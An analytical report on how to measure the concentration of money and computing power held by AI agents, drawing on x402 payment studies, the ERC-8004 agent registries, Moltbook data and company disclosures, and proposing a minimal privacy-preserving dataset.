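The largest public record of spending by AI agents comes from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request. Coinbase introduced it in May 2025 and later handed it to the Linux Foundation, according to BTC-ECHO's *Stablecoins statt Netflix-Abo?*. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply that has been part of the web's HTTP standard since 1997. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) explains that websites had little use for it for more than twenty years, because no payment system could handle charges of a few cents cheaply. A purchase works like this:

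1. An agent asks a server for something, such as a set of data or an answer from a language model.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer that amount.
4. A go-between called the facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the transaction fee.
5. The server delivers what the agent asked for.

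Each payment involves a payer, a recipient and a facilitator. The blockchain records the facilitator's address as the sender of the transaction, so an analyst who counted senders would be counting facilitators.

Google, Stripe and OpenAI back other payment standards for agents. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, compares four standards for TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company. He finds that x402 is the most widely adopted, and the only one whose full volume is visible on public blockchains. About 99.6 per cent of the value paid through x402 is in USDC.

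### Identifying the payments

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues counted x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The blockchain doesn't label payments as x402, because the web request happens elsewhere. It records only an authorised USDC transfer, which other software can also make. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) counts every such transfer and treats the total as an upper bound. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers that a known x402 facilitator submitted.

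| What the analyst counts | Transfers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All USDC sent by any address that ever submitted an authorised transfer | not given | $42.3 billion |
| All authorised transfers | 140.3 million | $772 million |
| Authorised transfers submitted by a known x402 facilitator | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |

Restricting the count to known facilitators removes less than 3 per cent of the transfers but 94 per cent of the value, so the dollar total depends heavily on the list of facilitators. The list seems sound, because Ling and colleagues combined two independent lists that agreed on 29 of 30 facilitators, and the thirtieth had submitted only 0.01 per cent of the payments.

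The 136.7 million payments went from 491,587 payers to 116,781 recipients and averaged 32 cents. The team found another 49.5 million payments, worth 9.0 million dollars, on Solana, another blockchain. It had to use a looser rule there because Solana has no equivalent of the authorisation record.

### Concentration by payer, recipient and facilitator

| Measure | Base | Solana |
|---|---|---|
| Gini of the number of payments sent, across payers | 0.987 | 0.985 |
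| Gini of the number of payments received, across recipients | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Gini of the value sent, across payers | 0.989 | 0.981 |
| Largest payer's share of payments | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| Largest recipient's share of payments | 23.1% | 64.5% |
| Largest facilitator's share of payments | 63.5% | 67.7% |
| Fewest payers that sent more than half of payments | 112 | 271 |
| Fewest recipients that received more than half of payments | 3 | 1 |

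The Gini coefficients are of little use for comparing concentration on the two blockchains. On Solana, one recipient receives nearly two-thirds of all payments, while the largest recipient on Base receives less than a quarter, yet the Gini coefficient among recipients is slightly lower on Solana.

The HHI is also misleading here because one facilitator can use many addresses. The 30 facilitators on Base use 129 addresses, and an HHI calculated from those addresses is 292, which would suggest healthy competition. But the addresses ranked fourth to twelfth each submitted between 3.24 and 3.26 per cent of payments, which Ling and colleagues take as a sign that one operator was dividing its traffic evenly. Grouping the addresses by facilitator raises the HHI to about 4,450, based on the published totals. Payments also look more concentrated among payers after grouping. When the team grouped wallets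 that appeared to belong together, the number of payers needed to account for half of all payments fell from 112 to 3. A later section explains how such grouping works.

### Money that returns to its sender

The usual signs of fake trading are little help in identifying these dominant payers, because a genuine agent is also automated and may send identical tiny sums around the clock. Ling and colleagues instead checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They grouped wallets that had the same funder, if that funder had almost no other business, and wallets whose addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be chance.

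| Category | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: the payer pays itself, or the money provably never leaves the group | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: payer and recipient are in the same group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed: the recipient is outside any group the payer belongs to | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets, which paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other.

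The largest internal group belongs to an operator called lnpay. Its funder put in 10,000 dollars and gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 dollars each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's central address, nearly a quarter of all x402 payments on Base, and none to an outside seller. The central address received 415,765 dollars in all and returned 98.3 per cent of it to the funder, so the payments cost the operator about 6,900 dollars.

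This doesn't prove that lnpay has no customers. It could be using the blockchain as an internal ledger for real business done elsewhere, and Ling and colleagues make no claim about its intentions. They also tested how much their result depends on shared funding, the weakest evidence that wallets belong together. If every group of wallets linked only by shared funding were actually made up of independent customers, fictitious and internal payments would still make up 72 per cent of the total, down from 85 per cent.

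The value of independent activity can only be placed between 187,861 and 20.3 million dollars. The upper limit includes every payment that could not be shown to be fictitious. The lower limit includes only payments from payers with no known link to the seller, made to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue, the main directory where agents can find sellers. Most of the unattributed money went to addresses whose owners could not be identified. A statistical model classed 88 per cent of the unattributed payers as similar to manufactured ones. But the model was trained on the judgements of seven people, who may have mistaken real agents for scripts, and the research team rightly left it out of the main results.

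The Gini coefficient of 0.987 among payers therefore reflects concentration among operators more than among agents. The three wallets that paid themselves made a fifth of all the payments in the study, but those payments did not increase their holdings.

The x402 network also lacks the cycle of earning and reinvesting that could make rich agents richer. Its wallets divide almost completely into those that pay and those that receive, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 is a perfect division. Agents that sell services could accumulate money, but there is little sign of that yet. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base use only 811 payment addresses, of which 624 have ever received a payment. Their median lifetime revenue is $3.96.

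### Campaigns that look like trends

A rise in payments on x402 usually means that an operator has started a campaign. The number of payments on Base peaked in November 2025, when the number of payers was already falling.

| Month | Active payers | Payments per payer |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 175,234 | 23 |
| November 2025 | 118,764 | 541 |
| December 2025 | 46,791 | 920 |
| January 2026 | 14,581 | 832 |

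The largest daily jump, of almost two million payments, came on 13 November, when the three self-paying wallets started. The largest fall came when they stopped. In June 2026 a single payer and recipient caused a jump of nearly 400,000 payments a day. The December release of a new protocol version had no visible effect.

Operators can do this because extra payments cost them almost nothing. Facilitators pay the transaction fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about 356,000 dollars for the 280 days, or a quarter of a cent per payment. Operators also benefit from high counts, because public rankings order services by number of payments. On 1 January 2026, when Coinbase began to charge for each payment it submitted, the daily number of payments fell by almost 700,000.

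These campaigns are a serious source of false signals for early detection. The Gini coefficient among payers fell from 0.99 in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.93 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 0.97 in the second. It fell because the big operators wound down their campaigns over the winter, and rose when a few narrow campaigns followed in the spring. An analyst who treated the payers as independent agents would mistake these changes for concentration easing and then returning.

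### Which payers are agents?

Hodge counted about $52.7 million that facilitators had processed in 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. After removing payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, he classed $25.6 million as likely commerce. Even a payment to an independent seller may come from an ordinary script rather than an AI agent.

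He then applied two tests for agents. The permissive test counts as agents all payers whose average payment is under a dollar and whose amounts vary. The strict test also requires activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. The share of the screened commerce that appears to come from agents is 0.6 per cent (about $154,000) under the strict test and 7.5 per cent (about $1.9 million) under the permissive one.

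The weak point is the requirement that amounts vary. Hodge assumes that an agent tries different services at different prices, while a script repeats one purchase. He admits that many agents may do a single job and pay one service repeatedly, in which case the test would wrongly exclude them. A simple script that buys from a service with changing prices would also wrongly pass the permissive test. Nobody can measure either error without a set of payers known to be agents. The strict figure of $154,000 is close to Ling and colleagues' minimum of $187,861, but this is weak corroboration because the first covers payers that behave like agents and the second covers sellers in a catalogue.

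Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over 24 hours, with 0 meaning a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for payers of catalogued services and 0.08 for fictitious payers. Much of the genuine demand on x402 apparently follows people's waking hours, even if software makes the payments.

Other counts of x402 activity differ widely. FintecDaily reports figures that Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis company, published in October, and BTC-ECHO uses totals from the tracking site x402scan. Visa's *agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted volume. x402intel's *How can researchers measure the x402 market without using self-reported calls?* (2026) counts only payments it could match to a catalogued seller and describes its result as a lower bound.

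| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| FintecDaily | All chains, to September 2026 | over 165 million | over $50 million |
| BTC-ECHO | All chains, to autumn 2026 | 236 million | $56.5 million |
| Visa | Since May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
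| x402intel | Base, 30 days to October 2026 | not given | $27,462 |

The dates account for only some of the differences. Ling and colleagues found 186 million payments on Base and Solana by June, more than Chainalysis found on all chains by September. The x402intel figure, which works out to about five dollars for each of 5,617 buyers, comes from a little-known site and deserves caution.

Activity has also fallen sharply. BTC-ECHO reports about three million payments in the latest 30 days, compared with 64 million on Base alone in November 2025. Growth may have moved elsewhere. The founder of the payment company t54 says agents have made more than 10 million payments on the XRP Ledger, up from almost none three or four months earlier, according to COINTURK's *XRPL üzerinde AI ajan ödemeleri 10 milyon işlemi aştı*. But on Base, t54 was part of a group that made 29.5 million payments, of which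 0.9 per cent went to anyone outside the group. An operator's own unscreened count is therefore weak evidence of demand from agents.

### Platforms that claim autonomous trading

If agents are building up money in public, trading platforms seem a likely place. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined projects that say they use AI to invest in cryptocurrency. The three have ties to Stanford University and the research group Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), but also to two cryptocurrency companies, Pantera Capital and Ava Labs.

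Yu and colleagues chose ten projects, covering a range of strategies, from more than 1,900 labeled as AI. Only three actively traded with pooled funds. Two put money into passive strategies such as lending for interest, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the ten had public wallet addresses, but the researchers couldn't verify whether software or a person had started any of the trades. One platform had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025, and its team said that most had only basic connections to outside services. The ten projects are not a representative sample, so three in ten is not an estimate for the whole industry.

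Having a wallet does not settle the question either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet lets an agent pay without a person's approval, but does not make it more intelligent or stop whoever runs its server from switching it off.

Unlike the x402 studies, Yu and colleagues report holdings. They list the peak value of each of ten agents' treasuries, from 2,244 dollars to 23.0 million. The largest, held by a trading agent called Eliza, makes up 84 per cent of the total. The uncorrected Gini of the ten values is 0.82 and the HHI is about 7,160, so these values are more concentrated than the ten wallets in the invented example. However, the peaks occurred on different dates, so they do not describe the distribution at any one time. The treasuries also consist largely of little-traded tokens, whose prices can collapse. By the end of November 2025, Eliza's treasury was worth 138,957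 dollars, 99.4 per cent below its peak.

That fall is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. Yu and colleagues calculate that the treasuries they studied still had a combined profit of 34.3 million dollars in February 2026, and that Eliza's was well in profit. One explanation is that assets had left Eliza's treasury. The method uses daily balances and treats every decrease as a sale, so it could count a transfer to another wallet as a profit.

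According to a much-quoted figure from this paper, the top 1 per cent of wallets captured 81.4 per cent of all gains. The figure covers only the 259,016 wallets that made a profit, and these belonged to people and firms that bought the agents' tokens, so it does not measure what the agents themselves hold. Token prices are also a poor guide to agents' holdings, since Eliza's tokens were worth 2.7 billion dollars at their peak, over a hundred times the highest value of its treasury.

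Records from inside a trading platform are more detailed but have similar problems. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two fleets of agents over six months. In one fleet, most trades were simulated and only 5,035 transactions used real money. That fleet had between 336 and 599 agents, depending on the rule for inclusion. If the additional 263 held nothing, counting them would raise a Gini coefficient from 0.60 to 0.78. On one day in July, 86 of the 91 active agents ran on the same model, so their results were probably far from independent. The operators supplied the figures.

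### Payments do not reveal holdings

In the lnpay group, $10,000 of starting money was enough for $415,765 of payments, so payment records can greatly overstate what a group holds.

Liu, Ji and Lin (2026), in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, compared holdings with payments for two cryptocurrencies, Chainlink and Uniswap, over the same 90 days. Few of the holders are likely to be agents, but records for agents have the same form. The Gini of balances was 0.990 for Chainlink and 0.998 for Uniswap. Payments were much more evenly spread, with weekly HHIs of 421 and 386. An address's rank by balance barely correlated with its rank by number of trading partners (0.08 for Chainlink and 0.03 for Uniswap). Some of the best-connected addresses had a balance of zero because they passed on everything they received. An analyst with only payment records could not have worked out who held the money.

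Even with complete balances, measured concentration can depend on the analyst's choices. Liu and colleagues calculated the HHI of Uniswap balances under several reasonable rules about who counts as a holder, which kinds of address to leave out, how to treat time and whether to group addresses. The HHI for the same ledger ranged from 109 to 2,336 points, from far below the American merger threshold of 1,800 to well above it, while the Gini varied by less than 0.003.

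### When a top-up looks like growth

Most agents on x402 appear to spend money that someone else supplies, and excluding owners' deposits from growth is not enough for these agents. Suppose an agent starts the month with 20 dollars, receives 50 from its owner, spends 45 and earns nothing. It ends with 25 dollars, but without the deposit it would have minus 25, which has no logarithm. The size slope has no meaning for such an agent because its balance is an allowance from its owner. An analyst should study its spending and leave it out of the growth regression.

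Owners can also create a false size advantage. If the owner of an agent with 100 dollars adds 10 per cent to its balance each month, and the owner of an agent with 1,000 dollars adds 15 per cent, the measured slope is (ln 1.15 − ln 1.10) / ln 10, or 0.019. This is close to the slope of 0.02 that an early warning should detect, although neither agent has earned anything.

The treasuries in Yu and colleagues' study may have grown in a similar way. Nearly all of them reached their peak value after the agent's token had peaked, often days or weeks later. Yu and colleagues suggest that outsiders' money flowed in only after speculation had peaked. Their records could not separate such inflows from trading gains with certainty, because gifts and transfers look the same as purchases.

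To avoid these errors, an analyst would have to label each incoming transfer as a deposit from the owner, a payment from an outside customer or a transfer between wallets with the same controller. The blockchain shows only that money arrived. Tracing the source is not always enough. Ling and colleagues point out that a wallet company may legitimately fund all its users' agents from one account, which produces the same pattern as a group of wallets faking demand.

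### Who has the balances

Anyone can look up how much USDC each of the 491,587 payers on Base held at the end of every month, so the payment studies above could be extended to cover balances. The missing information is which addresses belong to agents and who controls them.

Custodial wallets, where a company holds money for its users, are harder to study from outside because each agent's balance may appear only in the company's own books. Those books would show an analyst each agent's balance, the customer behind it, and whether a transfer was a deposit or a payment, none of which the blockchain shows. Coinbase is unusually well placed to see this information because it sells wallets for agents and submits almost two-thirds of x402 payments on Base. It also has a financial reason to track balances. According to BTC-ECHO, its contract with Circle entitles it to all the income from the reserves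 behind USDC on its own platform and half of the income from USDC elsewhere. To calculate its share, Coinbase needs to know the total held on its platform, but not how much of it belongs to agents.

The public record could shrink further. *A402* (2026) proposes a system that would combine many agents' payments into one blockchain transaction and reveal only aggregated balances, partly to protect business secrets. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) proposes pooled accounts in which payments between agents change account balances without moving any assets. In its experiments, this cut idle money by 52 to 77 per cent compared with separate wallets. Operators therefore have good reason to adopt such systems, and analysts who count USDC transfers would miss the internal payments.

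Bank records would add the largest sums, but a bank often cannot tell which accounts an agent operates. Outsiders also cannot see most individual users' wallets. Giza, one of the projects in Yu and colleagues' sample, has 30,000 agents that manage $6.9 million for their users, an average of $230 each. Without the individual balances, outsiders cannot tell how concentrated that money is.

Agents that pay with their owners' cards have a spending limit but hold no money themselves. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). Card issuers and payment companies have records of such purchases, and the amounts may already be much larger than on x402. Digiday cites a forecast by the research company eMarketer that agents will complete $1.44 billion of American online retail sales this year, about 25 times the value of all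 x402 payments since the protocol began.

Companies have published little that would help detect concentration. Stripe has disclosed that daily spending through its wallet for agents rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November, Inc. Russia (2026) reports, but not the dollar amounts, and the starting point was low. Stripe's own records would show whether a few users account for most of the spending, but not what the agents hold, unless it also recorded the balances and limits behind each wallet.

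## Records of agents' accounts and computing power

Payment records rarely show which blockchain addresses belong to agents. The closest thing to a list of these addresses is the set of registries under ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. The registries opened on Ethereum in January 2026 and on Base and BNB Smart Chain (BSC) a few days later.

### The ERC-8004 registry

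The standard describes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file, stored elsewhere, that describes the agent and its services. The number is a token, so the owner can sell it or give it away. The owner can also name a wallet to receive the agent's payments. In the reputation registry, any address except those of the agent's owner and operators can rate the agent with a number and two labels. A validation registry would hold independent checks of agents' work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working version on any of the three blockchains.

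That study collected every identity and reputation record up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents whose valid file lists at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Gini of agents across owners' wallets | 0.733 | 0.133 | 0.708 |
| Share of agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
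| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7 per cent, have a valid file that lists a service, and some of those services may not work. Including the other agents distorts a count much as empty wallets distort a Gini coefficient, but many of them are easy to remove. Among agents that received a link to their file after registration, at least 84 per cent on each blockchain received it within a day, so an agent that still has no link after a month is probably a placeholder.

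The registry has grown since May. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a figure of more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October. That figure may cover more blockchains or registries than the May study did, so we can't calculate a growth rate from the two.

The ownership figures need as much care as the counts. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions registered 15,607 agents, nearly half the total, which helps explain the high Gini there. BSC has almost no bulk registration and a Gini of only 0.133, but this may not mean that ownership is widely spread. Two template descriptions cover 85 per cent of the BSC agents that have a usable description. Tens of thousands of people may have used the same app, or a few operators may have opened a new wallet for each agent, and the Gini would be low in either case.

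A wallet can also appear to own agents that it doesn't control. An account linked to Nookplot, an agent platform, received 6,975 agents on Base when they were registered and then transferred 6,909 of them, each to a different address. Another platform, UniAgent, keeps 1,243 agents in one shared contract. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) includes ownership transfers, so an analyst could at least follow agents that are transferred after registration.

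### Feedback from coordinated reviewers

Ratings could be an early sign of concentration if well-rated agents attract more customers and then more ratings. The reputation registry has about 155,000 ratings, but most seem to come from coordinated groups. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* traced each reviewer's address back to the account that first sent it money, and flagged reviewers that shared a source. Flagged reviewers wrote 41 per cent of the ratings on Ethereum, 96 per cent on BSC and 93 per cent on Base. Without those ratings, 87 per cent of the rated agents on Base would have none.

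A shared source of money is weak evidence by itself, as it was for the x402 wallets. The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence, because their members worked through long lists of agents and gave the same scores with the same labels. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever made the type of USDC transfer that x402 uses, so the rest cannot have been paying customers on that protocol. A test for preferential attachment on these ratings would mostly measure how the reviewers' scripts select agents to rate.

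Some reviewers use the rating to report an agent's revenue, which would be valuable if anyone verified it. Base has 732 such records, averaging about 1,640, apparently in dollars. By contrast, the x402 payments that the study could attribute to agents on Base averaged $16.74 per agent, with a median of 70 cents. The reported revenue could have come through other channels, but the registry does not require evidence.

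Even genuine payments are hard to match to registered agents. An analyst can attribute a payment with confidence only if it goes directly to a wallet that only one agent has declared, and several agents may declare the same wallet. On the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace for agents' services, customers pay into a shared escrow account, which later pays the provider at an address that differs from its registered wallet. Of the 669 ratings on Base that cite an x402 payment, 668 lead to that escrow account.

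### The people behind Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides a rare count of the people behind its agents. The security company Wiz found that the site had left its whole database open to outsiders. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. A person could create any number of accounts with a simple loop, and the site did not check whether an AI model was running them.

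Far fewer agents were active on Moltbook than were in the database. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) analysed fourteen days of posts and comments by 55,932 agents, about 4 per cent of the number in the database. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 agents in the 61 days to 29 March. Moltbook claimed more than 2.8 million on its home page, as reproduced in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

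Researchers disagree about whether the active accounts are really agents. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) treats all 46,872 accounts in its data as AI agents because Moltbook links each one to an account on X. The link is evidence that a person has claimed the agent, but a person could also write its posts. Wiz confirmed that people could post as agents with an ordinary web request. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that a person writes the files that set each agent's beliefs and posting rules, and that some owners probably give their agents much more freedom than others do.

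Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many accounts ran by themselves. OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents, wakes an agent at regular intervals of four hours or more. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, and gaps of 0.5, 1, 1 and 13.5 hours give 1.37. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classes the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as influenced by people. The rest were ambiguous.

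The main evidence for this method comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 88 per cent had irregular timing, as expected if their owners were watching closely. But a shutdown also makes timing irregular. An agent that posts exactly every four hours would score 1.44 over 21 gaps between posts if one of those gaps was the shutdown, so the method works only if the calculation excludes it. Regular timing does not prove independence either, since an owner can schedule advertisements.

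The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of agents or controllers. Accounts matter more for the access they give to other resources. Wiz found that some agents had sent each other working keys to OpenAI's services in private messages. Anyone who read those messages could have used computing power at someone else's expense, and no record of holdings would have shown the change.

### Units of computing power

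Analysts can count computing power in several units. An accelerator-hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour. Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, so a count of tokens measures how much text the model has processed. Concurrent instances are copies of an agent running at the same time.

The unit used to measure computing power can reverse the ranking of agents. Suppose one agent rents eight chips and runs a single copy of itself, while another rents no chips and runs 99 copies through a model company's online service. The first agent has 100 per cent of the rented chips but 1 per cent of the running copies.

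Accelerator-hours and tokens are flows, like payments. The equivalent of an account balance is the capacity an agent could use now, such as reserved chips, prepaid credits or its account's usage limit. An agent may use little of a large limit, so an analyst who recorded only usage would miss a holding that could quickly become important.

Converting everything to dollars allows comparisons, since a token from a large model costs more to produce than one from a small model. But it makes the figures sensitive to prices. If all prices fall by the same percentage, the intercept of the growth regression changes but the size slope stays the same. If one company halves its prices, its users will seem to have cut their use by half.

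### Who can see agents' use of computing power

Cloud companies record which customer rented a machine so that they can bill for it. They do not need to know whether a person or an agent started a job, or how many agents share an account. Usage logs can distinguish between agents if the customer gives each one separate credentials or labels its jobs, but cloud companies generally leave that choice to the customer.

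AI developers' own logs come much closer to the records needed to detect concentration. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes regular public figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it analysed more than a billion decisions that month. The company must therefore have very detailed records of what agents do.

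The 30,000 figure is much less informative about concentration because it counts the agents running at one moment, not how long each lasted. August could have had 30,000 agents that each ran all month, or about 22 million that each ran for an hour before being replaced, too short a time to have a monthly growth rate. Anthropic's published figures also divide computing power by purpose. In one week in July, 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research went to safety work, but the figures do not show how the remainder was spread over agents.

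OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough idea of how unequal usage can be. In mid-August, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the person at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. If usage follows a log-normal distribution, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.9 in log usage and a Gini coefficient of about 0.82, with the top tenth of researchers accounting for nearly three-quarters of the total. Two data points are too few to test whether the distribution is log-normal, and both figures are minimums. They also measure people's use of agents, with money assigned by the organisation, so they don't show whether heavy users grow faster.

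Public datasets on computing power mostly cover data centres and firms. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Records of this kind could show that a few firms own most of the chips, but they would not show that an agent had rented a thousand of them.

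### Rules and proposals that would create records

Several proposals would make agents easier to identify. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should go beyond a name or wallet address and link its operator, service address, model or software version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that ERC-8004 adopt one standard test of whether an agent is live, and that it limit how much each person or organisation, rather than each address, can influence ratings. Running the liveness test regularly would also show analysts roughly when each agent stopped working.

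Governments have created or proposed other records, though for different purposes:

- In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. This would improve records of who controls an account, but it would not cover American customers or distinguish between a customer's agents.
- The European Union's AI Act provides for a database in which companies register high-risk AI systems. One entry covers a product, of which thousands of copies may be running.
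- California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. An agent that lawfully built up a large balance would not be an incident.

OpenAI argues that the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators will look at safety practices, incidents and the pace of research. Neither plan covers agents' holdings, but an evaluator with that access could calculate a size slope from the internal logs if Anthropic agreed.

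### The smallest useful dataset

A dataset with one row per agent per month and six fields would be enough to compute all the statistics discussed so far. For 10,000 agents over a year, it would have 120,000 rows, which an ordinary laptop could process.

| Field | Who has it now | What is missing | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting agent identifier | ERC-8004, wallet companies and AI developers, each with its own numbering | A link between an agent's wallet, cloud account and model sessions | The size slope, which needs the same agent in two months |
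| Controller | Wallet, cloud and model companies know their customers, and ERC-8004 shows an owner's address | A way to match the same controller at different companies | The HHI and top shares, which come out too low, and the tail exponent |
| Model, with dates of changes | The owner and the model company | A public record of when owners switch models | The distinction between ability and size, and reliable standard errors |
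| Holdings of each resource at the end of the month | Public blockchains, wallet companies, banks and cloud companies | A list of which accounts belong to agents, and a common unit for computing power | Every statistic |
| Inflows, split into grants, earnings and transfers | Wallet companies can see part of this, and owners know the rest | Labels on incoming money | The size slope, which counts owners' deposits as growth |
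| Reason for exit | The owner | Almost everything, since a ledger shows only an empty wallet | The size slope, which comes out too low when failures vanish |

The identity that *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes would cover the first three fields, and public blockchains already cover part of the fourth. The last two fields are the hardest to obtain because they depend on the owner's intent.

The identifier needs a rule for copies. If an agent starts seventeen copies of itself and they all spend from one wallet, counting eighteen agents would mean dividing the balance arbitrarily. A workable rule is to assign identifiers by authority over resources. Copies that share a budget share an identifier, and a copy that receives its own budget gets a new one, with its parent noted in the record. If an owner replaces an agent's model, the agent keeps its identifier and the model field records the date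 of the change.

The inflow field also has to include money that goes back to the owner, as a negative grant. Suppose an agent starts a month with 100 dollars and ends with 130. During the month its owner added 20, another wallet with the same controller sent 15, and customers paid 40. The agent must have spent 45, so spending needs no field of its own. Judged only by the two balances, the agent grew by 0.26 in log terms, but without the 35 dollars from its owner and the other wallet it would have lost 5 dollars, a log growth of −0.05.

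For each exit, it would be enough to record one of four reasons: the agent ran out of money, the owner closed it for another reason, the holdings moved to another identifier, or the reason is unknown. If the holdings moved, the agent's record should continue under the new identifier. If many exits have unknown reasons, the slope could be badly wrong.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A monthly list of balances, income and controllers is close to a collection of bank statements. Replacing names with codes would help protect privacy, but someone who knew one payment or balance could often work out whose record it was. A public register would also let competitors look up what a firm's agents earn and which suppliers they pay.

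Companies have their own objections, and a recent case shows how much they may withhold. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR studied internal data on the speed of Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

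That defence is weaker for concentration statistics, because a size slope would reveal little about how to train a model. Under the METR agreement, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. A similar agreement could let an outside assessor calculate the statistics inside a company and publish only the results.

Companies could also publish totals instead of individual records. Anthropic already does something like this for usage data, with a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions by about 235,000 people. For concentration, a few well-chosen totals lose surprisingly little information. To estimate the size slope, each company would publish five numbers a month: the number of agents (n), the sum of their log sizes (x), the sum of their log growth (y), the sum of x², and the sum of x times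 y. An analyst would add each of these across companies and calculate:

slope = (n × sum of xy − sum of x × sum of y) / (n × sum of x² − (sum of x)²)

The result is exactly the slope that the merged individual records would give. Publishing the sum of y² as well would let the analyst calculate the ordinary standard error.

The HHI can be calculated from only the total holdings and the sum of squared holdings. Suppose again that five of the ten wallets (60, 15, 4, 2 and 1) are on one platform and five (7, 5, 3, 2 and 1) are on another. The first platform reports a total of 82 and a sum of squares of 3,846, and the second reports 18 and 88. The combined HHI is 10,000 × (3,846 + 88) / (82 + 18)², or 3,934, the same as before. For the Hill estimate, the companies would agree on a threshold and report how many agents are above it and the sum of ln(holding / threshold) for those agents. With a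 threshold of 3, the first platform reports three agents and a sum of 4.89, and the second reports two agents and a sum of 1.36. Alpha is then 5/6.25, or 0.80, also the same as before.

Analysts cannot calculate the exact Gini in this way because it depends on how agents rank across all the companies. They could estimate it if companies reported the number of agents and their combined holdings in each of several size bands. The analyst would then assume that all wallets in a band are equal. For the ten wallets, bands of under 3 units, 3 to 9, and 10 or more give an estimate of 0.602, compared with the true value of 0.664. Narrower bands would reduce the error. The estimate is never too high, because the assumption removes the inequality within bands.

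Totals protect privacy only when many agents contribute to them. An outsider can work out from the first platform's two figures that its largest wallet holds between 47 and 62 units, because the largest holding must be at least the sum of squares divided by the total and at most the square root of the sum of squares. The true value is 60. A company with few agents, or with one dominant agent, would have to send its figures to an assessor, who would combine them with other companies' figures before publication.

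Published totals also cannot show whether a controller has accounts with several companies. If the owner of the wallet with 60 units on the first platform also owned the one with 7 on the second, the HHI would be 840 points higher (2 × 60 × 7) than if the wallets were counted separately.

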